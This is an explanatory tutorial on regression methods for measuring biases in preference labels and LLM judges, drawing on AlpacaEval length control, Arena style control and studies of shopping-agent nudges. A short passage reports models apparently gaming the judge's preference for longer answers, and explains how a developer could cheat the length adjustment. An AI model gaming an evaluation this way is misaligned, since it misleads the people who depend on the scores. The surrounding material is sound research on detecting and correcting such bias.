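Estimating interactions takes a lot of data. Each task has half of the pairs, so each task's length coefficient has a standard error of about 0.024. The difference between the two coefficients has a standard error of about 0.034, twice that of the average effect. A difference of 10 points between tasks would be clear, but a difference of 5 points would not. To estimate the difference as precisely as the average, the analyst would need four times as many pairs. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* includes 54 coefficients for how preferences vary with the prompt, but it has over 128,000 votes.

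### Choices by AI shopping agents

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used LPMs to study AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software. The agent opened two product pages in a simulated online shop and had to put the better product in its basket. Some pages included a "nudge", such as "This product is a best seller!"

The researchers combined 50 pairs of products, 10 nudge texts and three conditions (no nudge, first product nudged, second product nudged), which gave 1,500 trials for each of 17 models. Thirty people also made 50 choices each. The data had two rows per trial, one for each product, and the outcome was 1 for the product chosen. The covariates were whether the product was cheaper, higher rated, nudged or viewed first, plus interactions among these and with the model.

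The regression included a fixed effect for each trial, so the estimates came only from comparing the two products in the same trial. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| o4 Mini | +11.1 | +81.2 | +12.4 | +8.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +64.7 | +30.2 | +1.4 |
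| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

Each coefficient is roughly the gap between the two products' chances of being chosen. One of the two must win, so a gap of 20 points means a split of 60% to 40%. In otherwise even pairs, people therefore chose the nudged product about 55% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product about 94% of the time. A regression with one row per trial and the differences between the products as predictors would have given coefficients half as large for the same choices.

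The trials were not independent, because each pair of products appeared in 30 trials per model and each nudge text appeared with all 50 pairs. The researchers therefore clustered the standard errors by both nudge text and product category. This method adds the variance estimates from clustering by text and by category, then subtracts the estimate from clustering by each combination of the two, which would otherwise be counted twice. For preference labels, the natural choice is to cluster by grader and by prompt.

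Two-way clustering is appropriate here, but clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and there were only 10 nudge texts. The results that only just reached statistical significance therefore deserve some caution. The largest effects would remain significant even with much larger standard errors. The researchers' logistic version of the analysis gave similar estimates, which had a correlation of about 0.93 with the linear ones.

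The price effect depended heavily on what else differed between the products. When the researchers picked new pairs with identical ratings, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30.2 to 93.2 points. They suggest that agents look at ratings first and use price when the ratings are equal. When they also edited the pages so that the prices matched, no model clearly favoured the product that had been cheaper, so the agents had been responding to the price itself and not to something else about cheaper products. If graders also treat length as a tie-breaker, a length coefficient from pairs of very unequal quality will understate how much length matters between responses of similar quality.

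Cherep and colleagues also checked whether the effect of price was linear by adding the second, third and fourth powers of the price advantage to an LPM. The effect was closer to a step. Being clearly cheaper helped, but further price cuts made little difference. An analyst of preference labels can make the same check on length, or group pairs by length difference and compare A's win rate in each group with the model's predictions.

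### Reporting the results

A results table should show the coefficients with and without the other covariate, so readers can see how much the control changed them. This table gives the estimates for the invented dataset in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Length only | Similarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length difference, per 120 words | 10.0 (1.5) | | 8.0 (1.7) |
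| Similarity difference, per 0.10 | | 8.2 (1.6) | 5.0 (1.7) |
| Intercept | 50.0 (1.5) | 50.0 (1.6) | 50.0 (1.5) |
| Share of variation explained | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The note under a real table should list the embedding model, the type of standard error, and the clustering variable. Here each pair has its own prompt and grader, so robust standard errors without clustering are enough.

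An accurate summary would be "Among pairs with the same difference in prompt similarity, each additional 120 words in A relative to B was associated with an 8-point higher chance that the grader chose A (95% interval 4.6 to 11.4)." The following shorter versions are all inaccurate.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Longer responses are 8% more likely to win." | Going from 50% to 58% is a 16% increase, and the sentence does not say how much longer. |
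| "Graders reward length regardless of content." | The regression holds only similarity constant, so the extra words may contain useful information. |
| "Length matters more than similarity." | The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of 2.8, and it depends on how much each feature varies in this dataset. |
| "Graders have no position bias." | The interval for the intercept runs from 47% to 53%, so a small bias is possible. |

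## Using a logistic model, and how public leaderboards do it

A linear probability model can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. In the invented dataset, suppose A is 720 words longer than B (+6 standard deviations) and 0.20 more similar to the prompt (+2 standard deviations). The linear model predicts that A's chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.08 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.08, or 108%. A logistic model fitted to the same labels would predict about 92%.

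The logistic model uses the same covariates but bends the straight line into an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

*z* = *a* + *b*₁ × (length difference) + *b*₂ × (similarity difference)

Here *z* is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, so without position bias the intercept is 0 instead of 0.5. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable.

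### Converting log-odds to percentage points

At probability *p*, the logistic curve has a slope of *b* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *b* is the coefficient. Near even odds, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, so a change of 0.08 in probability corresponds to about 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32 in log-odds. The same 0.32 changes the probability by less when one response is already the favourite.

| A's chance before | Log-odds before | A's chance after adding 0.32 | Gain |
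|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| 80% | 1.39 | 84.6% | 4.6 points |
| 95% | 2.94 | 96.3% | 1.3 points |

Some papers report odds ratios instead. A coefficient of 0.32 multiplies the odds by exp(0.32), or 1.38. Readers easily mistake this ratio for "38% more likely to win". Starting from even odds, the chance of winning rises by only 16%, from 50% to 57.9%.

The average marginal effect converts a logistic coefficient back into percentage points. The analyst multiplies the coefficient by *p*(1 − *p*) for each pair, where *p* is that pair's predicted probability, and averages the results. In the invented dataset, *p*(1 − *p*) averages about 0.238, so a coefficient of 0.336 gives an average effect of 0.336 × 0.238 = 0.08, the same 8 points as in the LPM. The quick conversion gave a coefficient of 0.32 because it uses *p* = 0.5 for every pair. For a yes-or-no trait, the analyst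 calculates each pair's predicted probability with and without the trait and averages the differences.

### When the two models give different averages

Horrace and Oaxaca argued in 2006 that ordinary least squares gives biased estimates when the true regression line falls outside 0 to 1 for some observations. Researchers have since cited their paper both to reject the linear probability model and to defend it when few predictions are out of range. *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models* (Chen, Martin and Wooldridge, 2023) argues that the share of predictions out of range is a poor guide to whether the model is suitable.

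Horrace and Oaxaca assumed that the probability follows a ramp, which rises in a straight line and goes flat at 0 and 1, and they asked whether least squares recovers the ramp's slope. An analyst usually wants a covariate's average effect instead, and a linear probability model can estimate that well even when it gets the slope wrong. The two differ because a covariate has no effect where the ramp is flat, so its average effect is the slope multiplied by the share of observations on the rising part. With a slope of 0.40 and 78% of observations on the rising part, the average effect is 0.31.

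Chen, Martin and Wooldridge tested this on simulated data that followed a ramp, so both the LPM and the logistic model had the wrong shape. Each row of the table shows averages over 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, and effects are in percentage points.

| Distribution of the covariate | LPM predictions outside 0–1 | True average effect | LPM | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1% | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
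| Bell curve, steeper ramp | 12% | 31.2 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| Skewed | 2% | 9.3 | 4.8 | 11.0 |
| Skewed, steeper ramp | 7% | 22.0 | 4.8 | 21.0 |
| Evenly spread over a wide range | 27% | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

When the covariate followed a bell curve, the LPM was accurate even with 12% of its predictions below 0 or above 1. When the covariate was skewed, the LPM estimated only half the true effect, although just 2% of its predictions were out of range. A theorem partly explains the accurate results. If all the covariates jointly follow a bell curve, the LPM's coefficients equal the average effects, however many predictions are out of range. The simulations also included a yes-or-no covariate, which the theorem does not cover, and in the second row the LPM slightly overstated that covariate's effect (47.7 points instead of 44.1).

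When responses are randomly ordered, the distribution of their length differences is symmetric around zero, because swapping A and B only reverses the sign. But it often has long tails, since most pairs are close in length and a few are very far apart. Those few pairs have a large influence on a least-squares line. If extra words stop mattering at such large differences, the LPM will understate the average effect. Using the logarithmic or relative difference shortens the tails and makes the choice of model less important.

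The choice between an LPM and a logistic model can change a conclusion. Chen, Martin and Wooldridge reanalysed 1,976 mortgage applications to test whether white applicants were approved more often than similar minority applicants. The LPM estimated a gap of 5.3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.8, so its 95% interval just includes zero. The logistic model estimated a gap of 7.1 points with a standard error of 2.2, so its interval clearly excludes zero. Many of the covariates, such as income, were heavily skewed, and 18% of the LPM's predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1.

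### Interactions and added covariates

An interaction can exist on one scale and not on another. If extra length always adds 0.32 to the log-odds, a logistic model needs no interaction between length and quality. An LPM fitted to the same data would need one, because the extra length adds 8 percentage points in an even contest and only about 1 point when A is much better. Length therefore matters more between evenly matched responses on the probability scale, but not on the log-odds scale. Readers can follow the result more easily if the analyst reports the predicted probabilities for each group of pairs, whichever model produced them.

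Logistic coefficients can also change when the analyst adds a covariate unrelated to length. Suppose that response A is better in half the pairs and worse in the other half, regardless of length, and that extra length adds 1 to the log-odds that A is preferred in both halves.

| Pairs | A's chance at equal length | A's chance with extra length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
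| A is worse | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| All pairs | 50% | 61% | 11 points |

In a logistic model with only length, the rise from 50% to 61% gives a coefficient of 0.45. Adding quality more than doubles the coefficient, to 1, although quality was not a confounder. The average effect is 11 points in both models. An analyst who wants to show how much a control changed the length effect should therefore compare average marginal effects or LPM coefficients, not log-odds.

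### Few labels per grader or prompt

Separate intercepts cause problems for both models when groups are small. If each grader has an intercept and labels five pairs, some graders will choose the left response all five times. A high enough intercept explains all five of those labels, so they don't affect the logistic model's estimate of the length effect. Even if graders chose at random, one in 16 would pick the same side all five times, and with only two labels each, half would.

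The logistic model drops such graders, while the LPM keeps them and in effect averages in a length effect of zero. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (Beck, 2018) reanalysed two political science studies and found that keeping groups whose outcome never varied made the LPM estimates 15% to 20% smaller. In one study, coming from the former Yugoslavia raised an applicant's chance of being refused Swiss citizenship by 30 percentage points with all municipalities included, and by 36 points without those where the outcome never varied. Either figure can be defended, depending on whether one believes the effect really is zero there. To compare the two models fairly, an analyst has to fit both to the same groups.

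A logistic model with many intercepts has a second problem, which is that it overstates the other coefficients. Earlier simulations that Beck cites found estimates twice their true size with two observations per group, and little bias with more than 16. Conditional logit solves this by taking the number of times each grader chose A as given and modelling only which pairs those were. For a grader who chose A in one of two pairs, the probability that it was the first pair is

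1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)))

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the length differences in the two pairs. The grader's intercept has cancelled out. In Beck's simulations with 50 groups of 10, ordinary logistic regression with intercepts had a typical error 45% larger than that of conditional logit. With groups of 100 the gap was 4%.

Conditional logit does not estimate intercepts, so it cannot predict probabilities or give an average marginal effect. Beck therefore runs a second logistic regression that keeps the coefficient from conditional logit and estimates the intercepts. In simulations with 50 groups of five, the linear probability model's estimates of the average marginal effect had a typical error 44% larger than those from Beck's method, but with groups of 20 the two were equally accurate. He generated the data from a logistic model, which gives the logistic methods an advantage.

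### The length-controlled win-rate change

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, from March 2026, covers 27,734 pairs of responses and three LLM judges. Software compares the embeddings of the two responses in each pair and finds features that often differ between them, such as fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it. Each pair gets a number for each feature, and the number's sign shows which response has more of that feature.

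The researchers calculate the length-controlled change in win rate for one feature at a time.

1. They keep the pairs where the feature is not zero and set *D* to 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative.
2. They fit a logistic model with an intercept *α*, a coefficient *β* on *D*, and a coefficient *γ* on the standardised difference in word count, *x*.
3. For each pair they predict the chance of winning twice, with *D* = 1 and with *D* = 0, and leave the pair's real length difference unchanged.
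4. They average the differences between the two predictions.

Suppose *α* is −0.2, *β* is 0.4 and *γ* is 0.3. For a pair of equal length, the predictions are 55.0% and 45.0%, a change of 10.0 points. For a pair two standard deviations apart in length, they are 69.0% and 59.9%, a change of 9.1 points. The reported figure is the average change over all pairs.

The researchers get a 90% interval by bootstrapping. They resample the original pairs with replacement 1,000 times, redo the whole calculation on each sample, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

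This is an average marginal effect for a yes-or-no covariate, and it is easy to interpret. But the model uses only the sign, so it treats slight and strong instances of a feature the same. It also controls only for length, so the estimate for one feature includes some of the effect of others that tend to occur with it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Leaderboards need one number for each model, and most get it from the Bradley-Terry model:

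P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

The analyst fits a logistic regression with the same fixed effects for the AI models as in the linear regression. The coefficients on these fixed effects are the models' strengths, in log-odds.

The log-odds scale suits rankings because differences in strength can be added and still give a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose model X beats Y 80% of the time and Y beats Z 80% of the time. In an LPM, each step adds 30 percentage points to an even 50%, so X should beat Z 110% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, each step adds 1.39 in log-odds, for a total of 2.77, so X should beat Z 94% of the time.

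Arena multiplies the strengths to match the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the site's open-source ranking code, includes a sample ranking from July 2025 data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 1,061. This 63-point gap means Pro should win about 59% of the votes between the two.

Adding a length difference to the regression gives each model's strength at equal length.

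### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was an influential automatic leaderboard in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared every answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate was the average probability that the judge preferred its answer to the baseline's. Developers found they could raise their models' win rates just by making them write longer answers.

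In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the log-odds of the judge's preference as the sum of three terms.

| Term | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | *θ*ₘ − *θ*_b | How much better the model is than the baseline |
| Length | *φ* × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) | How much the judge's preference moves with length |
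| Instruction | (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*_b) × *γ*ₓ | How hard this instruction is for the baseline, and how much that matters for this model |

Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. It turns a difference of one standard deviation into 0.76, two into 0.96 and three into 0.995, so extra length beyond two standard deviations has almost no further effect. All three terms change sign when the model and the baseline swap places, and all are zero when a model is compared with itself. The adjusted score therefore still behaves like a win rate, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

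Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change the existing scores. Finally they set the length term to zero, predicted the result on each of the 805 instructions and averaged the predictions.

For example, suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a *φ* of 0.8, and ignore the instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, or a 55% chance. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, or a 40% chance.

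To test the adjustment, the researchers told several models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates.

| Model | Win rate | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
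| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Adjusted | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points without the adjustment and by about 10 points with it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model that has to be concise may leave out something useful.

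The adjustment also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places in the ranking. The models that fell most were open models trained on preference labels. Dubois and colleagues think these had probably been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

After the adjustment, the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. The closer agreement suggests that the GPT-4 judge had rewarded length more than people did. It cannot show that the adjusted score is free of length bias, because Arena votes also favour longer responses.

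A developer could cheat the adjustment by cutting answers short whenever the model was doing badly. The model's losses would then coincide with short answers, the regression would attribute them to length, and the adjusted score would rise. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this with regularisation, a penalty on large values of *φ*. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first, and only the remainder to length. They kept the penalty weak and found that it did not affect the scores of models that were not cheating.

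### Arena's style control

In August 2024, Li and colleagues added four covariates to Arena's Bradley-Terry regression: the relative differences between the two responses in their numbers of tokens, Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Arena estimated one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model.

LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, published the original version of the post, *Does style matter?*, in 2024. It gives the coefficients after rescaling the covariates to make them comparable.

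| Covariates in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

If one unit is a standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that one more standard deviation of length raises an evenly matched response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. One more standard deviation of lists raises it to less than 51%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer responses that contain them. Leaving out Markdown hardly changes the length coefficient.

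The table shows how the controls changed some models' overall ranks.

| Model | No controls | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style accounted for much of the original ranking of the two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini. LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but with both controls its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it moved only from fourth to third. Changes in rank can also exaggerate small changes in score. Claude 3 Opus gained four places when the regression controlled for Markdown as well as length, even though the Markdown coefficients were tiny, because many models had nearly the same score.

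Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, because nobody varied response length at random. They planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

### What Arena does now

Arena still uses style control. Its *FAQ* gives this as one reason for choosing the Bradley-Terry model, which makes it easy to add covariates. Arena also keeps a separate style-controlled text ranking. After Gemini 3.5 Flash joined the leaderboard in May 2026, the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from that ranking, and a maintainer added it.

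Arena's adjustment varies between its leaderboards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking of models that search the web went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently for those models. Coefficients estimated on chat votes would therefore have corrected that ranking wrongly.

Arena has also used this method to control for things other than style. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added covariates for the number of emoji and the emotional tone of a response. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Since May 2026, the rankings for text, images, search and documents have included a covariate for each bias.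 The covariate for the left position works like an intercept that applies only to this kind of vote.

Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairs of models that appear often, so that they do not dominate the fit. This made the confidence intervals wider. In a later update, Arena began to show each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks consistent with the uncertainty in the scores. Comparing those ranges with and without style control would show whether a model's change in rank is larger than the noise.

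Scale AI's competing leaderboard uses the same approach. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a Bradley-Terry model that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time is an unusual covariate because it is not a property of the text, but people may lose patience with a slow model.

### Which model to use

An LPM is usually enough to estimate how much length or similarity matters on average in a single dataset of preference labels. Most predictions will be well inside 0 to 1, and readers can understand the coefficients without converting them. The main risk is long-tailed length differences, so it helps to check a histogram of them before fitting the model.

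A logistic model is better for ranking AI models of very unequal strength, for predicting judgements of individual pairs, and when many predictions are close to 0 or 1. When the regression has a separate intercept for each grader or prompt, and fewer than about 20 labels per intercept, conditional logit is safer for estimating the coefficient.

Fitting both models takes a few minutes. If the LPM coefficient and the average marginal effect differ by much less than a standard error, the analyst can report one and note that the other agreed. If they disagree, the analyst should report both and look for the pairs causing the difference, for instance by comparing A's actual win rate with each model's predictions at different length differences. The two estimates can both be wrong. In the third row of the simulations, the true effect was 9.3 points, but the LPM gave 4.8 and the logistic model gave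 11.0.

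## Comparing human and model graders in one regression

Suppose an LLM judge labels the 1,000 pairs in the invented dataset, and its length coefficient is 12 percentage points per 120 words. This alone does not show that the judge is making a mistake, because the people who labelled the same pairs also favoured longer responses, by 8 points. Developers usually want a judge that chooses as people would, so the useful figure is the 4-point difference between the two coefficients.

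### The grader-by-length interaction

To estimate the difference, the analyst gives each pair two rows, one with the human label and one with the judge's. A variable called *judge* is 1 in the judge's rows and 0 in the human rows, and it multiplies every covariate:

P(A chosen) = *a* + *b*₁ × length + *b*₂ × similarity + *judge* × (*k* + *d*₁ × length + *d*₂ × similarity)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the human coefficients, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the judge's coefficients minus the human ones. The term *k* allows the two graders to have different position biases. The table gives invented results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

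| | People | LLM judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length difference, per 120 words | 8.0 (1.7) | 12.0 (1.6) | 4.0 (1.6) |
| Similarity difference, per 0.10 | 5.0 (1.7) | 10.0 (1.6) | 5.0 (1.6) |

Similarity also needs an interaction with grader type. Without it, people and the judge would share one similarity coefficient. Because length and similarity have a correlation of 0.4 in these data, the estimated difference between the graders' length coefficients would then be 0.4 × 5 = 2 points too high, at 6 instead of 4.

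With a linear probability model, the analyst can subtract the human label from the judge's label and regress the result, which is −1, 0 or 1, on the two covariates. The coefficients are exactly *d*₁ and *d*₂. The subtraction also cancels anything that both graders reward equally. For example, if longer responses are more often correct, and people and the judge value correctness equally, both length coefficients rise by the same amount and their difference does not change. The effect of correctness does not cancel if the judge is worse at spotting errors.

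Using the same pairs for both graders also makes the estimated difference more precise. Its standard error is 1.6 if the graders disagree on 23% of pairs. The two-row version gives the same standard error when clustered by pair. If the judge had labelled a different 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be 2.3, and the interval for the 4-point difference would include zero.

The subtraction also works for scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies it to simulated ratings of 120 requests by language learners, with LLM scores built to rise more with length than the human scores. The average LLM and human scores had a correlation of 0.88 and almost the same mean, so the usual checks of agreement did not reveal the bias. Regressing the LLM score minus the human score on length showed that the difference grew by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each extra 9.5 words.

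*DeepRepoQA* (2026) reports a weaker link in real scores for answers about software code. The gap between LLM and human scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with answer length. LLM scores were 4.85 points below human scores for answers under 100 words, 1.16 below for answers of 100 to 300 words, and 3.06 below for longer answers. A single interaction coefficient would not capture this pattern, because the gap did not rise steadily with length.

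### Why two significance tests do not answer the question

Analysts often test each grader separately and compare the results. Suppose the length coefficient is 3.0 for people and 4.0 for the judge, with standard errors of 1.7 and 1.6. Only the judge's estimate is statistically significant, meaning that its 95% interval excludes zero. But the two estimates differ by only one point, which is weak evidence that the judge has a length bias and people do not.

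The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”…* gives a more striking case. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Both length coefficients in the table above are significant, so a reader who checked only for significance would miss the difference between them.

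### Researchers and LLM judges on scientific answers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* compares people with four LLM judges on the same pairs of AI answers. The pairs come from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers ask scientific questions and vote between two answers that cite papers. Removing ties and answers without citations left 12,249 pairs, with votes from 102 researchers on answers from 23 models. The voters could open the cited papers, while the LLM judges received only the text. Each LLM judge received every pair in both orders.

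The study fits a separate mixed-effects logistic model for each grader. The covariates are the differences between A and B in length, in unique content, and in the number, diversity and age of their citations. Diversity is high when an answer spreads its citations over many papers instead of repeating a few. The models let the intercepts and some of the covariates' effects vary between groups of pairs. The table shows average marginal effects in percentage points per standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

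| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while people showed no clear preference. The study does not test this difference directly, but its published intervals allow a rough test. The gap between Gemma and people is 12.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 if the two estimates are independent. The judges' standard errors may be somewhat too small, because their equations have no term linking the two verdicts on each pair, but the gap is far too large for this to change the conclusion.

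Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge responses, did not favour longer responses. The difference between its estimate and the human one could be noise. Telling the judges to ignore length changed only 1% to 3% of their decisions.

"Unique content" measures how much of answer A's meaning is missing from answer B. It compares the answers with each other, not with the prompt, so the study cannot show whether people and model judges differ on prompt similarity. An answer that restates the question would score higher on unique content if the other answer did not restate it.

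The gap on length seen in SciArena reversed in a second dataset, ResearchQA, where people with PhD-level training compared answers from two models. An extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points with people, but by only 9.1 with Llama, 11.2 with Gemma, 5.9 with Qwen and 2.0 with Skywork. This dataset has only 169 pairs, and the regression has no term for which model wrote which answer. If people preferred the wordier model for some other reason, the length estimate would include that preference. Even so, the SciArena results do not hold in every dataset.

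ResearchQA also shows how separate tests can mislead. Citation diversity had a significant effect on people's choices (+11.7 points) but not on Qwen's (+4.4). The difference is 7.3 points with a standard error of about 4, so these data do not establish that people and Qwen respond differently to citation diversity.

### When human labels are noisier

In the SciArena data, unique content and citation diversity both had smaller effects on human votes than on the votes of any model judge. This may be partly because the human votes are noisier, since they come from many people with different tastes, while each judge's votes all come from one model.

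Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warns that logistic coefficients depend on how much unexplained variation each group has. Suppose people and a judge weigh length against quality in the same way, but the random variation in people's choices has twice the standard deviation. A length coefficient of 0.4 for the judge would then be 0.2 for people.

Long and Mustillo (2018) describe comparing groups by probabilities instead. Near even odds, the effect of length is 10 percentage points for the judge and 5 for people. Length therefore changes the judge's choices more often, but this does not mean that the judge gives length more weight relative to quality. The ratio of the length coefficient to the quality coefficient can measure that relative weight, since noise shrinks both coefficients in about the same proportion.

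In the SciArena results, Gemma's length effect is about 0.8 times its unique-content effect. If people had the same tastes as Gemma but with more noise, their length effect would be about 0.8 times their unique-content effect of 4.2 points, or 3.4 points. The estimate is −1.2, and the upper end of its interval is 1.0, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Giving each grader its own length coefficient

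With many graders, a separate interaction for each one produces a lot of imprecise estimates. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a Bayesian model for this. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each coefficient, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Their model for choices between two responses is

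log-odds that A wins = *a* + (effect of the two models compared) + (grader's habit of choosing A) + *s* × (length difference)

where each grader has its own *s*. The model assumes that these length coefficients follow a bell curve around a common average, and it estimates both the average and the spread. As in a mixed-effects model, this pulls the estimates for graders with few labels towards the average. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the spread is 0.2. If a grader's own labels give 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, the model moves the estimate most of the way back, to about 0.42. With a standard error of 0.1, it would stay at about 0.78.

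The common average is a questionable assumption for comparing people with LLM judges, because it pulls the two groups' estimates towards each other. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give human and LLM graders separate averages for how generously they score, and an analyst can do the same for length. Whether the prior is suitable also depends on the units of length. It puts the average coefficient between −1 and 1 with 95% probability, which is reasonable if length is measured in standard deviations but far too wide if it is measured in tokens.

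All the paper's examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher, so they demonstrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. The length example has only two graders, the researcher and one LLM judge. Two graders provide almost no information about the spread across graders, so the estimate of that spread depends largely on the prior.

In any of these regressions, a non-significant difference does not show that a judge matches people. The paper therefore suggests that the analyst decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter. It gives ±0.18 in log-odds as a common choice, which is about 4.5 percentage points near even odds. The analyst can conclude that the graders are practically equivalent only if the whole interval around the estimated difference fits inside that range. In the invented dataset, the interval extends 3.1 points either side of the estimate,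 so the estimated difference would have to be 1.4 points or less.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, go further and use the comparison to correct the judge. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each pair has a hidden human score, and that the judge's score is

judge's score = *β* × human score + *γ* × length difference + (other covariates × their coefficients)

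A positive *γ* means the judge favours length more than people do. For a choice without ties, the judge's score is the log-odds that it chooses A. The researchers read the probability of choosing A from the model's output or estimated it from 50 repeated answers. They then estimated *β* and *γ* by fitting a logistic regression of the human labels on the judge's score and the covariates.

For example, suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance, A is two standard deviations longer, *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.3. The judge's log-odds are 0.85, so the corrected log-odds are 0.85 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.25, or a 56% chance that a person would choose A.

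The researchers tested Bridge with six judges on ratings from BigGen Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on votes from Chatbot Arena. With between 20 and 320 human labels, the corrected judgements predicted people's choices better on average than the raw ones, and their stated probabilities were more accurate. These corrections only rescaled the judge's scores and moved the cut-offs between verdicts, without using any covariates. In a later test, adding length and other features brought smaller gains. A developer who only wants better predictions may therefore not need a length control.

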